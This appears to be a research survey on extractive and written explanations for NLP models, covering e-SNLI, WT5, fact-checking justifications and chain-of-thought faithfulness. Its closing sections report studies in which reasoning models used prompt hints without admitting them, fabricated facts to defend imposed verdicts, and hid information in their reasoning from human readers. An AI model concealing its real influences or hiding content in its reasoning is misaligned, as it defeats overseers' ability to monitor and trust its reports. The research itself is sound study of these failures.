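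While writing a solution, their model can carry out any of 22 operations, such as multiplying two numbers or counting the ways to draw two cards from 52. It answered 36.4% of the test problems correctly, mostly ones that needed only one or two steps. Ordinary text generators scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options.

Lei and colleagues published their beer-review model in 2016. According to Ling and colleagues, another group was generating written explanations for image classification that same year. Models that wrote rationales therefore appeared about as early as neural models that selected them, which complicates the claim that writing lagged behind extraction.

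People had been highlighting film reviews to create extractive rationales since 2007, but datasets of written explanations came later. Camburu and colleagues say there had been little work on free-form explanations mostly because suitable datasets were missing. The 2023 survey attributes the delay to weak text generation. The two causes are connected, because a network that can't yet write needs far more examples to learn from.

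### Explaining before or after the answer

Camburu and colleagues used e-SNLI to compare two designs built from recurrent networks. In the first, a classifier predicts the label and another network then writes an explanation for it. In the second, a network writes the explanation first, and a separate classifier predicts the label from the explanation alone. This design is the written counterpart of a select-then-predict model. They also tried a version of the second design with attention, which lets the writing network look back at individual words of the two sentences.

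| e-SNLI, 2018 | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | none |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit. For the predict-then-explain model, they counted only the 80 pairs it had labeled correctly, since an explanation of a wrong label could not be correct.

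Explaining first seems to lower accuracy by about two points and produce much better explanations, but the models were also trained differently. The first was tuned for label accuracy, while the networks that wrote explanations in the other two were trained only for that task. Adding attention improved the explanations about as much as changing the design did. Even the best model got more than a third of its explanations wrong.

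Another e-SNLI experiment gives a better reason for wanting explanations. SNLI contains accidental clues. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair still got 66 of 100 labels right, but a similar network that had to write explanations from that sentence got only about 7 of 100 right. It is therefore easier to detect a model's reliance on such clues by reading its explanations than by checking its accuracy.

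Rajani and colleagues hoped that explanations would also improve the answers. Their system, CAGE, uses an early version of OpenAI's GPT to write an explanation from the question and the choices. BERT then reads the question, the explanation and each choice, and picks an answer. On the first version of the test, CAGE scored 64.7%, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier system. Part of the gain came from using BERT, but CAGE also beat BERT alone on the validation questions, by 72.6% to 63.8%.

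The gain disappeared on the second version, which had five choices per question. CAGE scored 55.7% and BERT alone scored 56.7%. Rajani and colleagues found that many explanations for wrongly answered questions contained the right answer, such as "dresser drawer" for a question about storing linen, but BERT hadn't used it.

BERT can answer without relying on the explanation in this design because it still has the question. But the explanations did affect its answers, since accuracy fell from 60% to 30% when Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 of them to be misleading.

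CAGE also has a variant that generates its explanation after seeing the answer. It produced the sentence about backpacks carrying food and supplies that the 2023 survey uses to illustrate abstractive rationales. The human explanation for the same question, "Backpacks are used on hikes", is arguably worse because it doesn't mention food.

To see how much the explanations revealed, Rajani and colleagues showed people an explanation without its question and asked them to pick the answer. People matched the model's answer 42% of the time with CAGE's explanations and 52% of the time with human ones. Guessing would give 33%.

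### One model for both kinds of rationale

A third design produces the answer and the explanation in a single output. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) did this with T5, Google's pretrained Transformer that treats every task as turning one text into another. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained the model to write the label, the word "explanation" and then the reason. For a complaint about a film's acting, the target output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".

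For tasks with human highlights, WT5 learns to write out the highlighted passages one after another, without a separate component for extraction. A program then looks for each passage in the input and discards any it can't find, which Narang and colleagues say was rarely necessary. They used the written explanations from e-SNLI and CoS-E, and the highlights from two datasets in the ERASER benchmark.

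The table gives results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. For each dataset, five people judged whether each of 100 explanations supported the label, and the majority judgment counted.

| WT5, 2020 | e-SNLI (written) | CoS-E (written) | Film reviews (extracted) | MultiRC (extracted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 92.3 | 82.7 | 99.0 | 86.6 |
| WT5's explanations that support the label | 90% | 30% | 94% | 50% |
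| Human explanations that support the label | 78% | 16% | 99% | 51% |

The task score is accuracy, except for MultiRC, where it is F1. These results were a large improvement at the time, though current models are far stronger. The 90% for e-SNLI can't be compared directly with the 64% from 2018, because supporting a label is an easier standard than explaining it fully and correctly. The low figures for CoS-E are due more to the dataset than to the model.

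WT5 also needed few written explanations. With only 100 from e-SNLI, it got a higher BLEU score than the best model of 2018, which was trained on the whole dataset. On CoS-E, 100 explanations worked as well as thousands. Extraction required many more examples. With 100 highlighted film reviews, WT5's overlap with the human highlights fell almost to zero, and on MultiRC it needed about 10,000 examples.

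This reverses the advantage that extraction had in 2016, at least for models that learn from human rationales. T5 could already generate text, so it only had to learn what an explanation looks like, whereas copying several exact passages from a long review was an unfamiliar task. Select-then-predict models still have one advantage, which is that they can learn from labels alone, without highlights. But the survey is clearly right that weak text generation was part of what made written rationales hard to produce.

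WT5 also learned to explain examples from a dataset for which it was given no explanations. Narang and colleagues trained it on explanations from e-SNLI and on only the labels from MultiNLI, which covers a much wider range of English. Raters accepted 82% of its explanations for MultiNLI. The 2018 predict-then-explain model, which was not trained on MultiNLI, produced correct explanations for only 1.9% of the MultiNLI pairs it labelled correctly.

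Explanations did little for accuracy by then. A model without them had already reached 83.7% on CommonsenseQA, a point above WT5 and far above CAGE. Narang and colleagues valued explanations mainly as a way for models to communicate, and they warned that WT5 could make up a plausible one.

### Contradictions and giveaways

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, showed that the best explain-then-predict model from the e-SNLI paper can contradict itself. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and chose entailment. When it was "The guy is outside", the model wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" and chose contradiction.

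They found such cases automatically, in four steps.

1. Take an explanation that the model has written and turn it into its opposite, by deleting "not" or by moving its content into a template for another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. Give the opposite explanation and the original first sentence to a second network, which has learned to work backwards and write a second sentence that fits them.
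3. Give the new pair to the original model.
4. Count a contradiction if the model writes one of the opposite explanations, word for word.

This method produced 540 different contradictions from 9,824 test pairs. In a sample of 100, 82% of the invented sentences were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. The true number may be higher, because the last step misses contradictions that are worded differently. But Camburu and colleagues found none when they searched by hand, so users might seldom run into one.

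They point out that a contradiction can mean either that an explanation is unfaithful or that the model's reasoning is bad. For this model, bad reasoning seems the more likely cause of the wrong label. The classifier saw only the sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside", so that sentence did lead to its answer, though nobody knows why the first network wrote it.

A classifier that reads only the explanation has another weakness, because the wording can reveal the label. "Just because" usually introduces an explanation for a neutral pair, and "implies" one for entailment. In Camburu and colleagues' 2018 paper, a classifier given only the human explanations picked the right label 96.8% of the time. Even after the rewriting, e-SNLI's explanations largely follow 28 templates tied to particular labels. Wiegreffe and Marasović defend some of these templates, since "X is another form of Y" is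 a natural way to explain an entailment. But a template can still signal the label as the codes in select-then-predict models do, while looking like ordinary English.

Hase and colleagues tried to separate such giveaways from useful content. They started from simulatability, meaning how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, here on the same input. Their observer was itself a T5 model. They called an explanation leaking if the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone, which was true of about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% of those in CoS-E. They then calculated

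score = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on the others)

where the gain is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, meaning that they give away the output. For those 80, the observer is right 70 times without the explanation and 78 times with it, a gain of 10 percentage points. For the other 20, the observer is right 12 times without it and 11 times with it, a loss of 5 percentage points. The score is the average of the two changes, ½ × (10 − 5) = 2.5. Comparing all 100 cases together would give a gain of 7 percentage points, which comes from the explanations that leak.

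Human explanations scored 14.7 on CoS-E and 4.3 on e-SNLI. The best model design, which writes a separate explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 10.3 on CoS-E and 6.7 on e-SNLI. In both of the paper's model families, explanations written for a particular answer scored higher than explanations written without one. The margins of error are wide, though, and the human advantage on CoS-E is clearer than the model's lead on e-SNLI.

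Hase and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations. The ratings didn't follow the new score, and their strongest predictor was whether an explanation gave away the answer. Human ratings like those reported for WT5 may therefore partly reward explanations for restating the label. Automatic scores were no more reliable. BLEU compares an explanation with a human reference that explains the correct answer, so it can reward a model that answers wrongly but writes an explanation of the correct answer. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers using e-SNLI usually fell back on checking 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

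### Is the explanation tied to the answer?

A model that writes its answer and explanation together might use one part of the network to imitate human explanations and another to choose labels. One way to prevent this is to make the model predict the label from the explanation alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested how much this lowers accuracy, using T5-Base (220 million parameters) for each network.

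| Accuracy with T5 | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.0% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Answer and explanation in one output | 90.8% | 64.8% | 55.6% |
| Explain, then predict from the explanation | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |

The last design lost little accuracy on e-SNLI but about 16 points on both versions of CoS-E. One reason is that many CoS-E explanations make sense only next to the question. The other is that the explaining network has to work out the answer implicitly before it can explain it, even though it was never trained on answers. So although this design had the best claim to faithfulness, it was too inaccurate to be attractive for common-sense questions.

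The single-output model also lost four to six points on CoS-E. Hase and colleagues found no significant loss with T5 in any of their four designs, so the loss probably depends on training details.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then applied their noise test to the single-output model to see whether its labels and explanations got worse together as they added more noise to the input. They judged the explanations by how much these helped another model find the correct answer.

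Labels and explanations broke down together as noise increased. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun" up to a noise variance of 15, with explanations such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At a variance of 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

In the second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues checked whether the same input words mattered for both the label and the explanation. They ranked the words by their importance for the label using gradients, which show how strongly a small change in each word's representation would affect an output. They then masked the top 10%, 20% or 30%, trained a new model on the masked texts and checked whether its explanations got worse. They also masked the words that mattered most for the explanation and checked the labels. On all three datasets,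 both kinds of masking did more damage than masking random words.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these results as passing a necessary check, and the results show no more than that. Suppose a model answered each question and also translated it into French. Enough noise would ruin both outputs at once, and masking the question's main words would hurt both, yet the translation would not explain the answer. The tests would detect an explanation unconnected to the input the model used for its answer, but they could easily miss one that drew on the same words and gave the wrong reason.

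## Fact-checking: both methods on one task

PolitiFact, an American website that rates politicians' statements, publishes a verdict on each claim, a long article about the evidence and often a short summary of the reasons. Automated fact-checkers try to do something similar, producing a verdict and a justification from a claim and some evidence. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) explains that the justification matters because simply calling a claim false often fails to persuade people and can even strengthen their belief in it.

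A long article paired with a short summary is what a summarization system needs for training, and researchers used such systems directly. Fact-checking is therefore the clear example of borrowing from summarization that Gurrapu and colleagues' argument lacks. Their survey lists four fact-checking papers, labels them all extractive, and leaves out two from 2020 and 2021 that tried written justifications.

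PolitiFact's summaries give a journalist's reasons for the journalist's own verdict. This is a drawback in training data, because a model that learns to reproduce them learns to explain someone else's decision.

### Choosing sentences and a verdict together

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used about 12,700 PolitiFact claims from the LIAR-PLUS dataset. PolitiFact's articles on the claims average 39 sentences, and the journalists' justifications average four. Each claim has one of six verdicts, from "true" to "pants on fire".

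Despite the title, their system extracts its explanations from the article. The journalists had written their justifications in their own words, so the researchers first had to identify which sentences a model should copy. For each article, a program picked the four sentences that shared the most word pairs with the justification, as measured by ROUGE-2. The researchers then trained a small version of BERT to recognise such sentences, using a design inspired by Liu and Lapata's summarizer. They trained a separate model to predict the verdict from the same claim and article.

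Atanasova and colleagues also trained one model to do both. Each task has some internal features of its own and shares others, and the model learns how much to mix them. Training minimises a combined cost:

cost = 0.9 × (error in choosing sentences) + 0.1 × (error in the verdict)

The weights bring the two errors to roughly the same scale. Requiring the model to reach a verdict as well is meant to help it choose sentences that matter for that verdict.

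| | Separate models | Joint model | Journalist's justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 35.7 | 35.1 | – |
| Verdict score (0 to 1) | 0.313 | 0.323 | 0.443 |
| Average rank for coverage (1 is best) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
| Average rank overall (1 is best) | 2.03 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Both readers infer the correct verdict | 23.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |

The verdict score is F1 averaged over the six grades. The score in the last column comes from a model that read the journalist's justification instead of the article.

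Joint training slightly lowered the overlap with the journalists' wording, but people preferred the result. One claim was that a congresswoman was the most absent member of Wisconsin's delegation, having missed nearly 17% of votes in one quarter. The separately trained model's extract ended with the question of whether she really was the "most absent" member. The joint model's extract included the answer, which was that the missed votes put her at the top of the delegation.

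However, the evidence from readers is thin. Three annotators ranked the justifications of 40 claims, and their agreement on overall quality was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator slightly preferred the separately trained model overall. In the last test in the table, two people read each justification and judged the claim true or false. They disagreed in 40% to 47% of cases, most often about the journalists' justifications.

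### Rewriting for readers without expertise

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, chose written justifications because medical evidence is full of terms most readers don't know. They collected 11,832 health claims, each with a label (true, false, mixture or unproven) and a journalist's text that serves as the explanation.

Some of these texts don't explain anything. About a third of the claims are Associated Press or Reuters headlines, which Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true. For these claims, the "explanation" is the summary of the news story. The explanation for the headline "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths" says that a man who had lost his wife and son urged lawmakers to protect patients from unsafe drugs. This is a fair summary, but it gives no reason to believe the headline.

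The system has two separate parts. One predicts the label from the claim and the five article sentences most similar to it. The best version used a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers and was right 69.7% of the time. The other part is Liu and Lapata's extract-then-rewrite summarizer, already trained to summarize CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Its input includes the claim and the whole article, but not the predicted label.

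Kotonya and Toni trained one version of the summarizer on health claims and another on claims about other subjects. On health claims, the health-trained version had a ROUGE-1 score of 32.3 and the other version 31.4, compared with 29.0 for the article's first three sentences.

Five people then checked the explanations of 25 claims for contradictions. One measure was whether every sentence in an explanation was compatible with the claim, with an allowance for false claims, which a good explanation should contradict. The journalists' explanations passed 98.4% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the general version and 76.8% for the health version. Training on health claims had raised ROUGE but apparently made the text less coherent on this measure, though 25 claims are too few to be sure. One claim was that Obamacare makes Medicare cover patients over 75 only if their own doctor admits them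 to hospital. The health version's explanation included the meaningless sentence "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage".

Because the two parts work independently, the system could label a claim false but produce a text that confirms the claim. Kotonya and Toni left this problem to future work.

### Milliseconds against a minute

*Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News* (Kazemi, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers the most direct comparison of copied and written explanations. Its extractive method, Biased TextRank, adapts the TextRank summarizer to a particular claim. It links similar sentences in an article and simulates a reader who repeatedly jumps from one sentence to a similar one. Occasionally the reader restarts at another sentence, which is more likely to be one that resembles the claim. The five sentences the reader visits most become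 the explanation. The method needs no example explanations.

The abstractive method used the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Kazemi and colleagues trained it further on articles, claims and the journalists' explanations. It sometimes produced gibberish or repeated itself, so they used Biased TextRank, an extractive method, to delete up to five of the least relevant sentences from each article before giving it to GPT-2.

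On LIAR-PLUS, Biased TextRank had a ROUGE-1 of 30.9, ordinary TextRank 27.7 and GPT-2 24.0. One claim was that nearly half of Oregon's children are poor. According to the article, 23% live below the poverty line and another 21% live in low-income families. Biased TextRank's extract included the deciding sentence, that by the government's definition about a quarter are poor, "not half". GPT-2 generated the false statement that about 47% of Oregon's children are not poor, and then added that the share of poor children "is not half yet. It's actually closer to half."

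Results were mixed on a second dataset, which came from a website that reviews health journalism using criteria such as whether an article discusses the costs of a treatment. GPT-2 scored slightly higher against the reviewers' written explanations (20.0 to 19.4), and Biased TextRank scored much higher against sentences that annotators had marked as relevant (23.5 to 15.7), so each method did better against references of its own kind. Classifiers that used the explanations to predict whether an article had met each criterion were right 65.7% of the time with Biased TextRank and 64.4% with GPT-2.

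Biased TextRank also took only milliseconds per explanation, while GPT-2 took about 60 seconds on a graphics processor, not counting its training.

Kazemi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that abstractive explanations "should be a priority". They reasoned that more readable and coherent explanations would intuitively be easier to take in. They had not tested this with readers, and nothing in their results supports it. Their position wasn't unreasonable, though, because GPT-2 was small and had fewer than 900 training examples per question on the health data, so its failures were weak evidence of what a better model could do. Gurrapu and colleagues took much the same position in their survey two years later. Extraction was still ahead on most of the measures, so both groups' preference for written explanations came from expectations about readers and future models.

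### Extracting first, then writing

*Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023) is the largest of these comparisons, with 960 combinations of datasets, models and settings. It uses 6,451 claims from PolitiFact and 1,838 from Full Fact, a British organisation whose justifications are about 30 words long, compared with 114 for PolitiFact's.

Their best extraction method took the sentences closest in meaning to the claim. To write justifications, they passed extracted sentences to one of four pretrained summarizers. The table gives the best ROUGE-1 score for each approach when they selected sentences by closeness in meaning.

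| | PolitiFact | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted sentences only | 39.3 | 30.0 |
| Extract, then write, with no fact-checking examples | 33.6 | 30.2 |
| Extract, then write, trained on the other website | 27.4 | 28.8 |
| Extract, then write, trained on the same website | 47.6 | 36.0 |

Writing won clearly, but only when the model had examples from the same website. Without them, extraction was better or about equal.

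Some of the gain probably came from imitating style. PolitiFact's justifications usually begin by repeating the claim and end with a phrase such as "We rate the claim False". A model that learns these patterns gains ROUGE points without explaining anything. Russo and colleagues point out that a program would score well if it always answered "It is not true that", followed by the claim. Models trained on PolitiFact also used its closing formula when responding to Full Fact claims, and occasionally wrote "we rate this statement as false" about a true statement. An extract is unlikely to make this mistake, though it may omit the reason for a verdict.

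One of their examples shows what a written explanation can add. The claim was that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in the UK. The extract repeated the claim and added that a regulator had recorded just over 1,470 deaths following vaccination, so a reader might well conclude that the claim was true. The written version said that a death reported after a vaccination "is no proof the vaccine was the cause". Similarity to the claim was a poor way to choose sentences here, because the sentences most like a misleading claim often repeat it.

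Russo and colleagues did not have people judge the results and call for studies that do.

### What language models changed

All four systems start from a finished fact-checking article. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a report on an entry in a fact-checking competition, calls this unrealistic because such an article is written only after someone has checked the claim. Large language models made this requirement easier to drop because they can write a justification from separate pieces of evidence, without training on journalists' examples. Entrants in the 2026 competition had to produce entire fact-checking articles.

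*Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, a survey by Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024), reports that written justifications dominate recent research because readers understand them more easily than highlighted words or lists of facts. Cost is still a concern; one method in the survey, which breaks a claim into parts and has a language model check each one, cost $20 per 100 examples.

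Fluent writing makes it more important to check whether the evidence supports the text. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) tested this for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*. They gave each model 100 political claims, each with its correct verdict and numbered passages of evidence, and asked for explanations that cited the passages.

One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar every time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. Passage 9 said that Facebook doesn't make donations based on shares. The researchers removed the citation of passage 9 from the explanation, showed people the passage and asked which sentences should cite it. If people pick the sentence that originally had the citation, the citation was probably accurate. If they pick that sentence and one other, F1 is 0.67.

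GPT-4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.63 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when it had selected the evidence itself. But the human judges checked only one citation per explanation. When Xing and colleagues had GPT-4 check every citation, it scored higher with the evidence selected by people (0.67) than with its own (0.60). By this test, every citation was accurate in only 31% of GPT-4's explanations when people selected the evidence, and in 9% when GPT-4 did.

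These percentages depend on which model is the judge. With GPT-3.5 judging, the 31% becomes 66%, although GPT-4's judgments agreed better with people's. Some of the errors may be harmless, since one passage can support two sentences. The models are from 2023, and current ones probably cite more accurately. Still, the result suggests that choosing good evidence, which is an extractive task, remained important after writing had become easy.

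### Summarizing evidence and explaining a verdict

Even perfect citations would show only that the evidence supports the explanation. Guo and colleagues distinguish good evidence, which helps a system reach the correct verdict, from a good justification, which must be faithful to the model even when the verdict is wrong.

Suppose a program rates every claim from a chain email as false without using the evidence. A summarizer attached to it could still produce an accurate, well-cited account of why a particular claim is false. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to believe the email. But an editor deciding whether to trust the program couldn't tell from the account that the program would also have rejected a true claim.

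Kotonya and Toni's system does nothing to close this gap, because its summarizer has no connection to the classifier. The systems of Kazemi and colleagues and of Russo and colleagues don't use a separate model to predict a verdict, so their justifications have no such decision to explain. Xing and colleagues give the language model the verdict, since they imagine adding explanations to an existing classifier. This makes a mismatch less likely, but the language model still receives only the classifier's decision, not the reasons for it. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, a 2026 paper, does the same and instructs its models to reach a conclusion consistent with the label.

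Joint training, as in the system of Atanasova and colleagues, goes further because the verdict and the choice of sentences depend partly on the same internal features. The improvement in coverage suggests that this has some effect. But the part that predicts the verdict still has the whole article and can use sentences that the explanation leaves out. The model also learns to choose sentences that resemble a justification of the correct verdict, even when its own verdict is wrong, as it often is, given its score of 0.323. The test with readers checked whether they inferred the correct verdict, not the model's. Joint training made the extracts more relevant to the claim, but the study doesn't show that they reveal how the model reached its verdict.

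*Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (Bilal, Nakov and colleagues, 2024) starts from the model's decision instead. A classifier reads a social media discussion and labels a rumour true, false or unverified. An attribution method then calculates how much each post contributed to that label, and a summarizer writes an explanation from the posts that contributed most. This approach needs no human-written explanations of verdicts for training.

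To test the result, Bilal and colleagues had ChatGPT read each explanation and infer a label. A match with the classifier's label shows only that the explanation fits the verdict. With the best version, the inferred label matched the classifier's for 30% of the rumours and differed for 46%, and for about 22% the explanation didn't point to any label. When ChatGPT saw only the single most influential post, its label matched in 11% to 12% of cases, so writing helped to combine evidence scattered across posts. But among the explanations that did point to a label, only about 40% pointed to the classifier's, compared with the 33% expected from guessing evenly among three labels. ChatGPT also agreed with human judges only about two-thirds of the time, so some of the mismatches may be ChatGPT's errors.

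*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested more directly whether a verdict depends on its justification. The model tested, LLaDA-8B, can fill in the words of its answer in any order rather than left to right. When asked to give the justification first, it still settled on a verdict within the first few steps and filled in the reasons afterwards.

Devasier then set the verdict to the wrong answer and had the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the imposed verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it defended the wrong verdict, usually with bad logic and sometimes with invented facts. One claim correctly said that the Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. When forced to call this claim false, the model wrote that the confirmation took place on September 26, although the evidence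 it had been given contained no dates.

In the reverse test, Devasier removed words such as "true" and "false" from a justification, then gave it to the model and had it choose a verdict. The model was right 97.1% of the time with justifications written by people and 57.3% with the ones it had written for wrong verdicts. So the justification can strongly affect the verdict if it comes first. But making the model write most of its justification before committing to a verdict lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the text often overturned a correct verdict. This was one fairly small model of an unusual design, and the claims came with good evidence, so longer reasoning may have had little to add.

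## Chain-of-thought: language models that write out their reasons

The first networks that wrote rationales learned from large sets of human explanations, such as e-SNLI. GPT-3 could instead pick up a task through few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern.

Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, tested GPT-3 and smaller models on four tasks with only 48 training examples each. People rated how well each explanation justified its answer, from 0 to 100. GPT-3's explanations averaged 51, and human explanations averaged 76.

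Better examples closed much of that gap. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a question with its correct answer, preceded by 8 to 24 explained examples from a pool of 115. When the examples came from CoS-E, GPT-3 copied that dataset's faults, including the phrase "rivers flow trough valleys". The researchers then replaced the explanations in the pool with about a hundred careful ones of their own. Judges preferred the explanations GPT-3 wrote from these to those in CoS-E, which has thousands of careless ones, by 78.9% to 7.2%. They still slightly preferred e-SNLI's explanations to GPT-3's, by 49.6% to 40.7%.

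But the researchers supplied the answers that GPT-3 explained. Its explanations may have given good reasons for those answers, but they can't describe how GPT-3 reached them. GPT-3 wrote good explanations even for questions it had answered wrongly on its own.

### Reasoning before the answer

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the reasons before the answer, as a series of intermediate steps they call a chain of thought. Because large sets of good rationales are expensive to create, they wrote only eight worked examples for math problems. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the solution shows "5 + 6 = 11" before stating the answer.

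With the eight examples, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, set a record on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. Given four examples, it came within 2% of the best result on the algebra problems for which Ling and colleagues had gathered about 100,000 written solutions. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

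The examples in the prompt soon became optional. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can produce a chain of thought without them.

Developers then built reasoning models, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes as systems trained with reinforcement learning to write extended reasoning before they answer. In the simplest version, the model attempts many problems with known answers, and training makes the attempts that reach the correct answer more likely, without anyone having to write the reasoning for it.

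In 2016, only extractive models could learn this way, because a network that wrote its own text could have satisfied the beer-review model's objective with a meaningless string such as "qqq". A pretrained language model already writes English, so its reasoning usually stays readable when training rewards only the answer. But a reward for correct answers still doesn't require a true account of how the model reached them. Young cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models hid information in their reasoning in a form that a human reader could not interpret.

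### A worked example

In one of Wei and colleagues' problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Without a chain of thought, the model answered 27. With one, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. When the model worked out the second sum, the "3" it had just written was part of its input. If someone had changed that 3 to a 4, the model would probably have answered 10.

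Suppose someone asks the model that answered 27 to explain its answer. This explanation is post-hoc, meaning that the model writes it after answering, so it can't have affected the answer. It may still be accurate, just as people can sometimes correctly explain why they made a mistake.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the reasoning has to come before the answer. When their examples put it after the answer, accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with no reasoning. A row of dots in place of the reasoning didn't help either, so the benefit came from the content of the steps and not just from the extra computation.

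This is good evidence that answers to hard problems depend on the reasoning written before them, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning mentions everything that shaped the answer. Writing the reasoning first also doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it, as Devasier found with LLaDA-8B's fact-checking verdicts.

### How common written reasons are now

Sun's 2026 thesis describes a move from highlights towards free text and written reasoning, but supports this with examples of papers rather than a count. The count by Mendez Guzman and colleagues stops in 2023 and covers only text classification. The shift is therefore hard to quantify, but there are other signs of it.

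*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines rationales as free-text reasoning steps, which a language model produces before its answer. Someone who learned the word from this definition wouldn't guess that a rationale could also be a highlighted passage from the input.

Zhu and colleagues also report that people increasingly add rationales by default when training smaller models, and that larger models now write them. They had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 datasets and kept only those that led to the correct answer. Training Llama 2 7B on them raised accuracy by more than 40% on each of four math datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. The purpose is to train a better model, as it was when Zaidan and colleagues highlighted passages in film reviews in 2007. A count of papers that mention rationales would include a lot of work like this, which isn't about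 explaining predictions.

Written reasons are nearly universal in products, since a chatbot answers "why?" in text. Young tested 12 reasoning models from nine developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Testing whether written reasons are faithful has not kept up with their use. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

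Researchers still use extraction, partly to help models write explanations. Two papers in Sun's thesis use highlights to guide written explanations. One feeds the highlights into the network as a graph, and the other uses pairs of matching or conflicting passages to steer a model towards explaining why it is uncertain. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) still treat scores for input words as one way to explain an output, alongside written explanations and chains of thought. Written rationales are probably the usual form now, but they haven't replaced the others.

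### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in prompts. In some prompts, the position of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure favoured a particular answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models used a hint while stating that they saw none.

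Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known test of reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

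Chen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for using hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the model's reasoning openly relied on the hint.

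| Hint | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

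The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to first place, so it added no text for the models to mention. Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints. They acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that worked through social pressure least often.

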